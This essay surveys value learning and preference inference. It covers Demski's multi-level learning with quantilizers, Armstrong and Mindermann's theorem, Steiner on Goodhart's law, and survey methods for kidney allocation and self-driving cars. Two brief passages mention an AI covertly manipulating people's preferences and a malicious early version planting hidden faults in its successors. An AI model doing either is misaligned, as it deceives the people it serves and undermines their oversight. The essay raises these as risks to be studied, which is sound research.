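Similarly, the system should not completely trust any one kind of feedback. It might learn that someone's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. People should also be able to criticise how it reached an answer, even when they can't fault the answer itself.

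Each solution to the problem of specifying values seems to raise the same problem again. If we can't write down the right values, we can have the system learn them, but then we have to specify how it should learn. If we have it learn that too, we have to specify how it should learn to learn, and so on. Demski proposes having one system learn at every level at once and use what it learns at one level to improve the others. No level is final, and people can correct any of them.

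Demski's first attempt at such a system uses quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of a fairly safe set of options instead of always taking the top one. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster once in 10,000 choices, picking from the top 5% makes disaster at most 20 times as likely, or one in 500, however bad the scores are. In Demski's version, the system also learns the scores, the safe set and the percentage, and repeats the process until another round would change nothing. Demski acknowledges that this falls short of the goal, because the system can't later reinterpret the feedback people give it, and a malicious early version could plant subtle faults in its successors and then disappear.

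Such a system would treat Ann's principles "never betray a friend" and "save the most lives" as rules that usually hold. It could learn from her reactions to other cases that warning a friend before reporting him isn't really a betrayal. It could also learn to give less weight to what she says just after a quarrel with Bob. If it recommended giving Bob a day because friendship was worth 2.3 lives, Ann could accept the recommendation and reject the reasoning. This kind of correction is harder to make with a weighted sum or a model of her choices.

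But if Ann means "never" literally, a system that allows exceptions to every rule contradicts her. The system also has to decide before the ferry sails, when it may still be learning what betrayal is. No kind of feedback is completely reliable, so nobody can test definitively whether it has learned correctly.

In a review of Demski's proposal, written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy argues that language doesn't have one correct form to learn. Journalists and novelists, for example, have different standards for handling facts. This is an even bigger problem for Ann, who is trying to decide which norms to follow, because a good friend and a good safety officer might follow different ones about Bob. Jérémy also doubts that systems that examine their own learning will all reach the same conclusions. Another critic worries that people give poor feedback on abstract questions about how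 to learn, because they miss points that would be obvious in a concrete case. If so, adding levels may add mistakes as well as corrections.

### What if Ann disagrees with the answer?

Armstrong expects that if an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably answer "no!". He suggests involving them in constructing the function to make them more likely to accept it. He also raises the possibility that the AI could subtly manipulate their preferences towards the function, if we were confident that this was safe. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let the person change the function instead.

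That seems the better choice, since Ann's objection may be a sign that the AI left something out. To revise the function sensibly, she needs to see what went into it. She can't tell from a total of 5.9 whether the AI gave loyalty too little weight or wrongly counted a day's warning as a partial betrayal. Armstrong's plan already produces a list of preferences and weights before adding them up, so Ann could use a weighted sum for today's decision, keep the list, and recalculate when she changes her mind.

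This would give up some of the stability Armstrong wants. If people's values are about to become fixed anyway, a carefully built function may well be better than whatever they drift into. Otherwise, fixing the function now could leave Ann with the values she happened to have that day. Armstrong recognises that many people see moral growth as central to who they are. He thinks they could still learn new facts and change their behaviour accordingly, but he hasn't found a satisfactory way to let their basic values keep changing without drifting at random.

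## Can a person's values be read off from behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a theorem supporting Armstrong's view that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. If they are right, anyone who infers a person's values from her behaviour has to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour, so the inferred values depend partly on what the modeller assumed.

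### Planner and reward

People don't always do what would get them what they want. Someone who loses at chess probably wasn't trying to lose. To infer a person's wants from her acts, an observer therefore needs some idea of how well she pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of behaviour into a reward, which scores each act in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into acts and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes:

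planner(reward) = behaviour

Inferring a person's values from behaviour alone is like trying to work out two numbers when you know only that they add up to 10.

Suppose a doctor called Maya gives a kidney to patient B, who has a dependent and has waited longer, rather than to patient A, who would gain more years of life. Each row of the table explains her choice.

| What Maya wants | Score for choosing A | Score for choosing B | How she turns scores into a choice |
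|---|---|---|---|
| To help whoever has waited longest | 2 | 7 | Picks the highest |
| To save the most years of life | 12 | 8 | Tries to pick the highest, but B's dependent sways her |
| To help whoever has waited least | −2 | −7 | Picks the lowest |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks B whatever the scores are |
| To do whatever she does | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest |
| To avoid whatever she does | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest |

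A colleague might well explain Maya's choice by saying that she cares about long waits, or that she is especially sympathetic to people with dependents. Her choice is equally consistent with her wanting nothing, or wanting to avoid everything she does. Nobody would offer these last two explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

Watching Maya make more choices wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Maya's choices are therefore compatible with wanting her patients to live, wanting kidneys to go to waste, or anything else. One compatible reward is for doing whatever she does, which is the trivial utility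 function again.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards. For example, doubling every score wouldn't change what a rational person does. Researchers can remove much of the other doubt by watching a rational agent in enough different environments. This won't work for Maya unless they know how rational she is, because her planner could be strange in every environment.

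This could matter a great deal for an AI assistant that tries to serve Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half as large as it could possibly be. An assistant that assumes nothing about Maya's planner can't rule out that this reward function is hers.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

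When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't exclude the degenerate explanations, even though those explanations look contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Maya's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour also reproduce it when we apply the planner to the reward. If the code for that step takes 100 bits, the planner and reward must together take at least 999,900 bits, or they would give us a shorter program for her behaviour.

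We can add the instruction "ignore the scores and do this" to the original program and give everything a reward of zero. If this adds 100 bits, the whole explanation takes 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible. The other degenerate explanations are about as short, because "pick the highest score" and "score 1 for what Maya would do and 0 for anything else" each take a few lines of code.

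A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour probably needs more information than the degenerate ones. In a study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to include how strong this bias is in each decision, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information isn't in the behaviour, because people have to judge which part of a choice is bias and which part is preference. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate explanations over the sensible one.

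It also can't exclude the opposite of the sensible explanation. Suppose planner p turns reward R into Maya's behaviour. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

and the reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a doctor who wants her patients to live from one who wants them to die and is consistently terrible at arranging it.

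Some people have suggested other measures, such as timing the program or requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that similar tricks defeat these too. One is to split all situations into two groups, then use the planner that ignores scores in the first group and the reward for whatever Maya does in the second.

### What the theorem leaves open

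The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Maya's behaviour is the single character "0" and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, which can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. This is a mild assumption for ordinary languages. To design a language that favours the sensible explanation, someone would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

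The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". The difference in length matters a lot because a common way of preferring simplicity halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so a sensible explanation even 100 bits shorter than a degenerate one would be strongly favoured. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) raised related worries about a draft. One complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments. Another called the assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but found the explanation they received convincing and raised the paper's score.

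The argument about the opposite reward doesn't need this conjecture. However short the sensible explanation is, its reverse is almost as short.

The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only behaviour. Observers usually know other things about people, and that knowledge might rule out degenerate explanations.

### Evolution, brains and what people say

Evolution might tell us which planners Maya is more likely to have, because many biases may have been sensible ways to save effort in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach assumes people want roughly what helped their ancestors to reproduce, and they clearly don't. Couples who use contraception, for example, are avoiding having children on purpose. Natural selection also acts on behaviour, and an ancestor whose wants and planner were both reversed would have behaved like everyone else and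 had just as many children.

Brain science is more promising, because two people can do the same thing for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that she will. We might be able to tell which she wants if we could see in her brain whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

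Evidence about brains can rule out many explanations of a person's behaviour once we assume which signals represent wants, but it doesn't provide that first assumption. For example, a part of Alice's brain may be active when she expects to win, but someone has to establish that the activity represents winning rather than, say, danger.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which behaviour also only partly reveals. Maya might have chosen B because she misread the chart and thought B would live longer.

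What she says about her values is also behaviour, so a planner that connects her choices with any reward can connect her words with it too. If she says that people who have waited longest should go first, her answer is evidence about her values only if we assume that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind. Both assumptions are reasonable in most conversations, although people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

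When a man stands at his front door patting his pockets, nearly everyone concludes that he wants to go in and can't find his keys. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well, they infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation. Perhaps people can understand one another because they have similar brains, and each can imagine what would make them act as the other person did.

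If people share the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour, an AI might be able to learn those assumptions from them. But people's agreement is far from complete. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational response to Allais's gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers would probably agree that Maya doesn't hate her patients, but they might well disagree about whether her concern for B's dependent was one of her values or a lapse.

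### Is there a true answer to find?

The theorem doesn't rule out that Maya has one true set of values that observers can't identify, but Charlie Steiner rejects this idea in a series of posts called *Reducing Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people try to maximise it, as when a school raises its test scores by teaching only the questions on the test. Writers on AI safety often worry that an AI will maximise a measure of human values that differs slightly from the true values. In the final post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that there are no true values for the measure to differ from, because a person is a physical system and even people who knew the exact state of Maya's brain could reasonably disagree about what she wants.

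The observer has to decide what counts as part of Maya. Suppose she follows a hospital checklist that gives patients a point for waiting over six years. If we treat the checklist as part of how she thinks, she cares about long waits. If we treat it as part of her surroundings, she may care only about following the hospital's rules. On both accounts, she would choose differently if the hospital changed the checklist, but her values would change only on the first. The observer also has to decide what to do when Maya wants different things on different days, and how to extend her wants to situations she has never imagined.

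These choices show that someone's values are hard to infer, but not that there is nothing to infer. Historians have to make difficult choices when they estimate the population of ancient Rome, even though Rome did have a population. Steiner needs the further claim that nothing makes one way of choosing correct. He mainly supports it by challenging anyone with a favourite method for finding true values to explain how it models people and why that way is good, then compare it with reasonable alternatives. The challenge is fair, and the trouble with defining ideal reflection suggests that it would be hard to meet, but it doesn't prove his claim.

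The disagreement affects what an AI should do when its models conflict. An AI might have ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate an exotic meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. If exactly one model is true and each is equally likely to be, the average rating is 101.8, so the AI should order the exotic meal. If all ten are rough descriptions of the same person, the rating of 1,000 more likely means that the tenth model has failed. Steiner wants AI systems to be cautious about situations where reasonable models disagree like this. One reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies.

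On Steiner's view, there can be several good accounts of a person's values, just as there can be several good maps of a city, but a map with the river in the wrong place is still a bad one. Steiner wants impersonal facts to support these accounts, and he wants the choice between them to depend on how people themselves want to be understood. An AI would have to infer those wishes too, so the method is circular, which Steiner accepts. He hopes to land somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of acceptable values, which would exclude an account on which Maya hates her patients.

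### What is a normative assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as rational, or about what people are likely to value, that we can't get from observation alone. Two examples are "People usually choose what they think is best" and "If someone later regrets a choice, it was probably a mistake." Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

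Assuming what people want can help us infer what they believe from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, mentions research on professional tennis. The researchers assumed that servers want only to win the game, which let them infer what the players believed about where to aim. They concluded that distorted beliefs were making the players serve badly. If they had assumed instead that the players' beliefs were accurate, they would have had to conclude that the players wanted something besides winning. The first assumption is much more plausible, but we know that from our understanding of tennis players rather than from the serves.

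An equally safe assumption about Maya is harder to find, because doctors can reasonably want several things for their patients. We could draw one from the judgements that people share about one another, or from Maya's own view of when she thinks clearly, although she may not notice some of her biases. Psychologists also have models of common mistakes, but they too had to decide what counted as a mistake.

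*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes two responses to the theorem: assuming a model of how people turn wants into behaviour, or learning one from data. Supervised learning needs examples labelled with the right answers, so somebody still has to decide first what the people in those examples wanted.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Any workable model of human rationality will be partly wrong, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Most methods assume that people usually choose the best option but make random mistakes, as in the model of the Moral Machine answers. *Supervised Reward Inference* reports that the usual version of this assumption identifies the best options only if people choose them most often. If a badly designed form regularly misleads Maya about how long patients have waited, more data will only make the observer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

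Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out which errors are harmless. An observer can be completely wrong about how random people's mistakes are, because this only stretches or shrinks all the inferred scores and leaves their order unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats this error as a change of scale, and derives a limit on how far the person's behaviour can fall short of the model's ideal. The limit grows with the square of the error, so halving the error from 20% to 10% cuts the limit to a quarter.

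An error about how much people discount the future can be far worse. Suppose Maya gives a patient a treatment that she values at 1 point, and she counts next year's points at 90% of this year's. An observer who assumes 91% could conclude that she gives the treatment itself −909 points and its results next year 1,000 points. On the observer's assumption, these add up to

−909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1

which matches her behaviour perfectly. At Maya's actual rate they add up to

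−909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9

so an assistant that used these scores with the correct rate would withhold the treatment. A smaller error in the rate can do the same damage if the scores are larger.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all the standard models. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every course of action the same way, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. If an observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions affect the world, they can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is below 0.5.

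These are worst cases. Few observers would believe that Maya assigns −909 points to a treatment and 1,000 to its results, and excluding such odd reward functions might avoid the problem. But the observer would then have to decide which reward functions are odd without excluding the true one, which is another normative assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead an observer to infer very wrong rewards. They add that their proof establishes this only for reward functions close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. They also cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

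An observer who infers a person's values from their behaviour may not notice that the model of behaviour is wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a standard method still produces a well-defined reward when its model of behaviour is mistaken, but that reward may differ from the person's own.

It is also hard to infer people's values from their behaviour while they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. How much her choices reveal depends on what we assume about how she learns. If we assume only that her choices get close to the best on average, we can learn that thrillers are her favourite, but no method is guaranteed to find out whether she likes comedies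 almost as much or can't stand them. If we assume that she picks films with a fixed degree of randomness and that her estimates of how much she likes each kind become accurate, we can also learn how much more she likes one kind than another.

Rawat and Rust describe some successes in inferring preferences from behaviour. Economists have fitted models to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Researchers have also inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used those preferences to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a common assumption is that the observer already knows the reward for one option in every situation, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". If this assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still fail when circumstances change. They also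 say there has been relatively little work on people who satisfice, as Simon thought most people do.

A model can predict people's behaviour well without identifying what they value. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, points out that two methods can produce the same behaviour while giving the reward different meanings. One method might attribute a driver's detour along the coast to a taste for scenery, and the other to a mistaken belief that the coast road is faster. Both would predict the detour, but only the first would give a reason to recommend it.

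## How do the modeller's questions and assumptions shape the values found?

Researchers who use a survey to learn people's values make normative assumptions before anyone answers a question. A team studying kidney allocation, for example, has to decide which facts about the patients to show, which answers to allow, what kind of formula to fit, and how to combine different people's answers. Each decision can change the values the team finds.

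Participants can respond only to the facts a survey gives them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two surveys on kidney allocation, and only the second showed how long each patient had waited. Someone who thinks the kidney should go to whoever has waited longest could not express this view in the first survey.

Showing participants a fact may also suggest to them that it ought to matter. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to the first patient, but most prefer to toss a coin if that is an option. A modeller who saw only the forced choices would conclude that a difference of one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney.

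### The option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine website also made people choose whom to save. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked about 2,350 people in Britain and the United States simpler questions about how self-driving cars should behave. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

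The website's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Fewer people might have picked the third option if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" both groups. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. The wording therefore matters a good deal, but it doesn't account for the main result.

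Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors to the website who, after judging its dilemmas, had set a slider for each of nine features, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The slider answers broadly matched the earlier choices on eight features, including strong preferences for saving more people and younger people. On the ninth, social status, visitors had tended to save high-status people in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, which may have made the two sets of answers more similar. The slider answers on age conflict with Bigman and Gray's first survey, in which about 80% of people wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally.

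Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

### Wishes about a whole policy

The wish that a car treat men and women equally is about how the car behaves across many crashes, and it doesn't determine what the car should do in a single crash where either a man or a woman must die. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that questions about single cases can miss wishes of this kind completely.

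In their model, a person has several priorities and scores whole policies on each one. A policy states what to do in every case. To answer a question about one case, she works out how much the policy's score on each priority would change if it chose one patient instead of the other. For some priorities, this depends on what the policy does in other cases. The question doesn't specify what it does there, so she has to combine the possibilities somehow, for instance by averaging them.

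In a version of their main example, a hospital will receive two kidneys this year. For each kidney, the candidates will be one patient from the north of the city and one from the south, and the northern patient would gain slightly more years of life. Tom cares only about years of life. Priya gives years of life a weight of 0.1 and sharing the kidneys between the two areas a weight of 0.9.

| Policy | Tom's score | Priya's score |
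|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys go north | 1 | 0.1 |
| One goes to each area | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both kidneys go south | 0 | 0 |

A researcher asks who should get the first kidney, and Tom picks the northern patient. Priya's answer depends on the second kidney. If it will go south, sending the first one north instead of south raises her score from 0 to 0.95. If it will go north, the same choice lowers her score from 0.95 to 0.1. These two changes average to a gain of 0.05. Her wish to share has cancelled out, leaving only her mild interest in years of life, so she also picks the northern patient. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second kidney.

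Tom and Priya have given the same answers to every possible question about a single case, but they want different policies. A model fitted to Priya's answers would send both kidneys north, which she considers almost as bad as sending both south. Asking her the same questions repeatedly wouldn't help. She might answer less consistently than Tom because her average gain is smaller, but a standard model would treat that as random error.

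Other wishes can produce misleading results. Suppose Omar wants the north to get 55% of the kidneys, and penalises each policy by the square of its distance from that target. With only two kidneys, the best policy sends one to each area. But sending both south misses the target by more than sending both north, so when he averages over where the other kidney might go, he always prefers to send the kidney in question north. Under the model, he therefore appears to want the north to get everything.

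The proof assumes that Priya treats every possibility for the other kidney equally. A real participant might guess what the hospital usually does, or she might treat the survey as a series and send the second kidney south because she has just sent the first one north. Her answers would then contain some evidence of her wish to share, but a model that scores each case separately would misclassify it as inconsistency.

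### Conflict and indifference

A modeller who forces a choice also assumes that people have an answer. Flanigan and Si distinguish two reasons they might not. Someone is indifferent when none of her priorities gives her much reason to choose either option, as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. She is in conflict when she has strong reasons on both sides, as when it will kill either her mother or 1,000 strangers.

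Their model therefore adds up the reasons for each option separately. Suppose a clear answer requires a total of at least 0.25 and a difference of at least a quarter of the total.

| Reasons for the first option | Reasons for the second | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Clear answer |

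A standard model, such as the one Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine answers, keeps only the difference, so it can't distinguish the first row from the second. Someone who doesn't care which option she gets will probably accept any decision, but someone in conflict, like the donor who couldn't rank literacy against longer life, may feel that either choice is a serious loss.

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging and going back and forth, in the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues. They found at least one sign in 18 of the interviews. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and one who would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Hedging can also be a normal part of thinking aloud, so these signs don't show how many people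 were still undecided at the end. The interviewers also asked people to rate five descriptions of how they decide, including following their gut, using if-then rules and adding up weights. None of the five descriptions covered being unable to decide, or caring about the overall pattern of decisions.

McElfresh and colleagues tested how undecided people respond when they are forced to choose. They gave 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney to two groups of about 60 people. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to toss a coin.

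| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to pick a patient | 83% | 17% | – |
| Could choose a coin toss | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Second group, ignoring coin tosses | 89% | 11% | – |
| Second group, splitting coin tosses equally | 77% | 23% | – |

Neither way of handling the coin tosses reproduces the forced answers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred a coin toss picked the more popular patient about 70% of the time when they had to choose. They leaned towards one patient, but apparently didn't think this was enough to decide who should get a kidney.

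In a larger survey, the researchers compared several explanations of indecision, and none fit everyone best. Some people seemed undecided when the patients were about equally deserving, and others when both had a strong claim. The researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit, so the evidence about any individual is weak. It is still a good reason not to treat every undecided answer as a tie.

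### Does it help to let people say they are undecided?

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much harm forced answers do. They left out wishes about whole policies and gave each of 40 simulated people a set of weights for five features of patients. When these people were undecided, they picked a patient in a way that didn't match the fitted model's assumptions. The table shows how much worse the resulting decisions were, judged by each person's own weights. The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst patient, and the worst loss is a share of the largest possible gap.

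| How undecided people picked | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little harm in typical cases but could do serious harm in unusual ones. The estimated weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. These errors matter little if the goal is only to make decent decisions on average, but they matter a lot if it is to learn what a person values.

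In a second set of simulations, letting people say they were undecided made their weights much easier to learn. Suppose patient A would gain four more years of life than patient B, who has one more dependent. If Priya picks A, we learn only that a dependent is worth less than four years to her. If she says she is undecided, a dependent must be worth close to four years to her.

At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2 when people could answer "undecided" and the researcher used those answers. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even if they chose exactly as the model expected, and 0.34 when the researcher discarded the undecided answers. Asking people whether they were in conflict or indifferent was hardly any better than giving them a single "undecided" button.

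These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random error. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision just to save effort. The program also chose each question to be as informative as possible, so an ordinary survey with random questions might benefit less.

### The same question on another day

Most surveys ask each question once. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to make 60 comparisons a day on ten days over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared every day, with the patients and the facts about them in different positions. In the larger study, they analysed answers from the 52 people who had completed at least half of the comparisons.

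In the three easy comparisons, people picked their usual patient more than 99% of the time. In the three hard ones, they departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer. People took longer over the hard comparisons when they went against their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason. They also changed their answers more often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. These close comparisons reveal the most about a person's weights, but people answer them least reliably.

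The researchers also fitted a separate model to each day's answers. Two one-day models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Comparing these figures can make people seem less consistent than they are, because each one-day model used at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used their answers from all the days. When the researchers simulated people who followed the same rule every day, the one-day models still agreed only 89% of the time. So about half of the apparent change from day to day could come from having too little data.

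### Choosing a formula and combining the answers

The researcher also has to choose a type of formula. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who decided by a short series of yes/no questions, and fitted a weighted sum to their choices. Even the most accurate weighted sum made a relatively large number of mistakes, and collecting more answers could not improve on it. Methods that choose each question based on earlier answers usually learn faster than methods that ask random questions, but they lost this advantage when the formula was badly wrong. Weighted sums did well on the real kidney choices, so the harm may often be small, but researchers can only check this by trying other formulas.

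If the survey is meant to guide public policy, somebody has to combine the answers. Suppose three people think a dependent is worth 1, 2 and 12 years of life respectively. Patient A would again gain four more years than patient B, but B has one more dependent than A. If the three people vote, A wins by two to one. If the researcher averages their weights, a dependent is worth five years and B wins. If the hospital also consults two parents, who say 6 and 8 years, B wins the vote as well.

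In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's judgments itself requires moral decisions about whose views to include, how to measure and weigh them, and which rule to use. They think that following people's combined preferences only moves the moral decision somewhere else, where it may be harder to see. Designers of AI systems often hope this approach will spare them from deciding which moral view is correct. Baum and Slavkovik also think that individuals should decide some matters for themselves. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want her phone to block such images, whatever the majority thinks.

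Combining people's answers can also hide indecision. McElfresh and colleagues imagine 16 people choosing between X and Y. If they must pick one, X wins by 10 votes to 6. If they may also say they are undecided, 7 do so, and Y leads by 5 votes to 4. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' hard comparisons, 52.9% of the answers favoured one patient, but people also went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between people therefore comes from individuals answering the same question differently at different times.

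### What can better questions fix?

Measuring people's values is still worthwhile despite these problems, because a hospital that surveys nobody still allocates kidneys by somebody's values. Every measurement needs a model, but researchers can state their assumptions and test many of them by repeating questions, varying the wording, adding options and comparing several formulas. A result that survives these changes deserves more trust. People preferred to save more lives in the Moral Machine dilemmas, on the sliders and in Bigman and Gray's surveys, but the preference for high-status people disappeared when visitors could choose equality.

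A different kind of question can reveal Priya's wish to share, which more answers of the same kind can't. If a researcher asks whether both kidneys should go north or one should go to each area, she and Tom will disagree immediately. Bigman and Gray did something similar when they asked 993 people which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the second's also depended on age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car.

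Comparing whole policies soon becomes impractical, because 20 kinds of case with two options each allow more than a million policies. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in their own words, and using those priorities to interpret their answers about single cases. A researcher who knew that Omar had a target share in mind wouldn't conclude that he wanted to send every kidney north. But this method can't measure how much Priya cares about sharing, because her answers about single cases would be the same at any weight below 1. The researcher would still have to ask her about policies. Someone would also have to decide whether "sharing" means giving each area an equal number or a number in proportion to need, and Priya may not have made up her mind.

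No study design can settle which answers should count when two reasonable methods disagree. Awad and colleagues think that people would be unhappy if cars acted on the bias towards high-status people that their choices revealed. That is plausible, but it assumes that people's considered views have more authority than their choices in a dilemma. Repeating a question can show that someone changed her answer, but not whether she made a mistake, changed her mind or found both patients equally deserving. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the data alone cannot resolve these questions.

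A survey also can't determine whether to average people's weights or let them vote. Baum and Slavkovik ask for such choices to be explicit, open to challenge and easy to revise. One way to do this would be to show participants the policy their answers produce before anyone adopts it, so that Priya, for example, would see that both kidneys were going north and could object.
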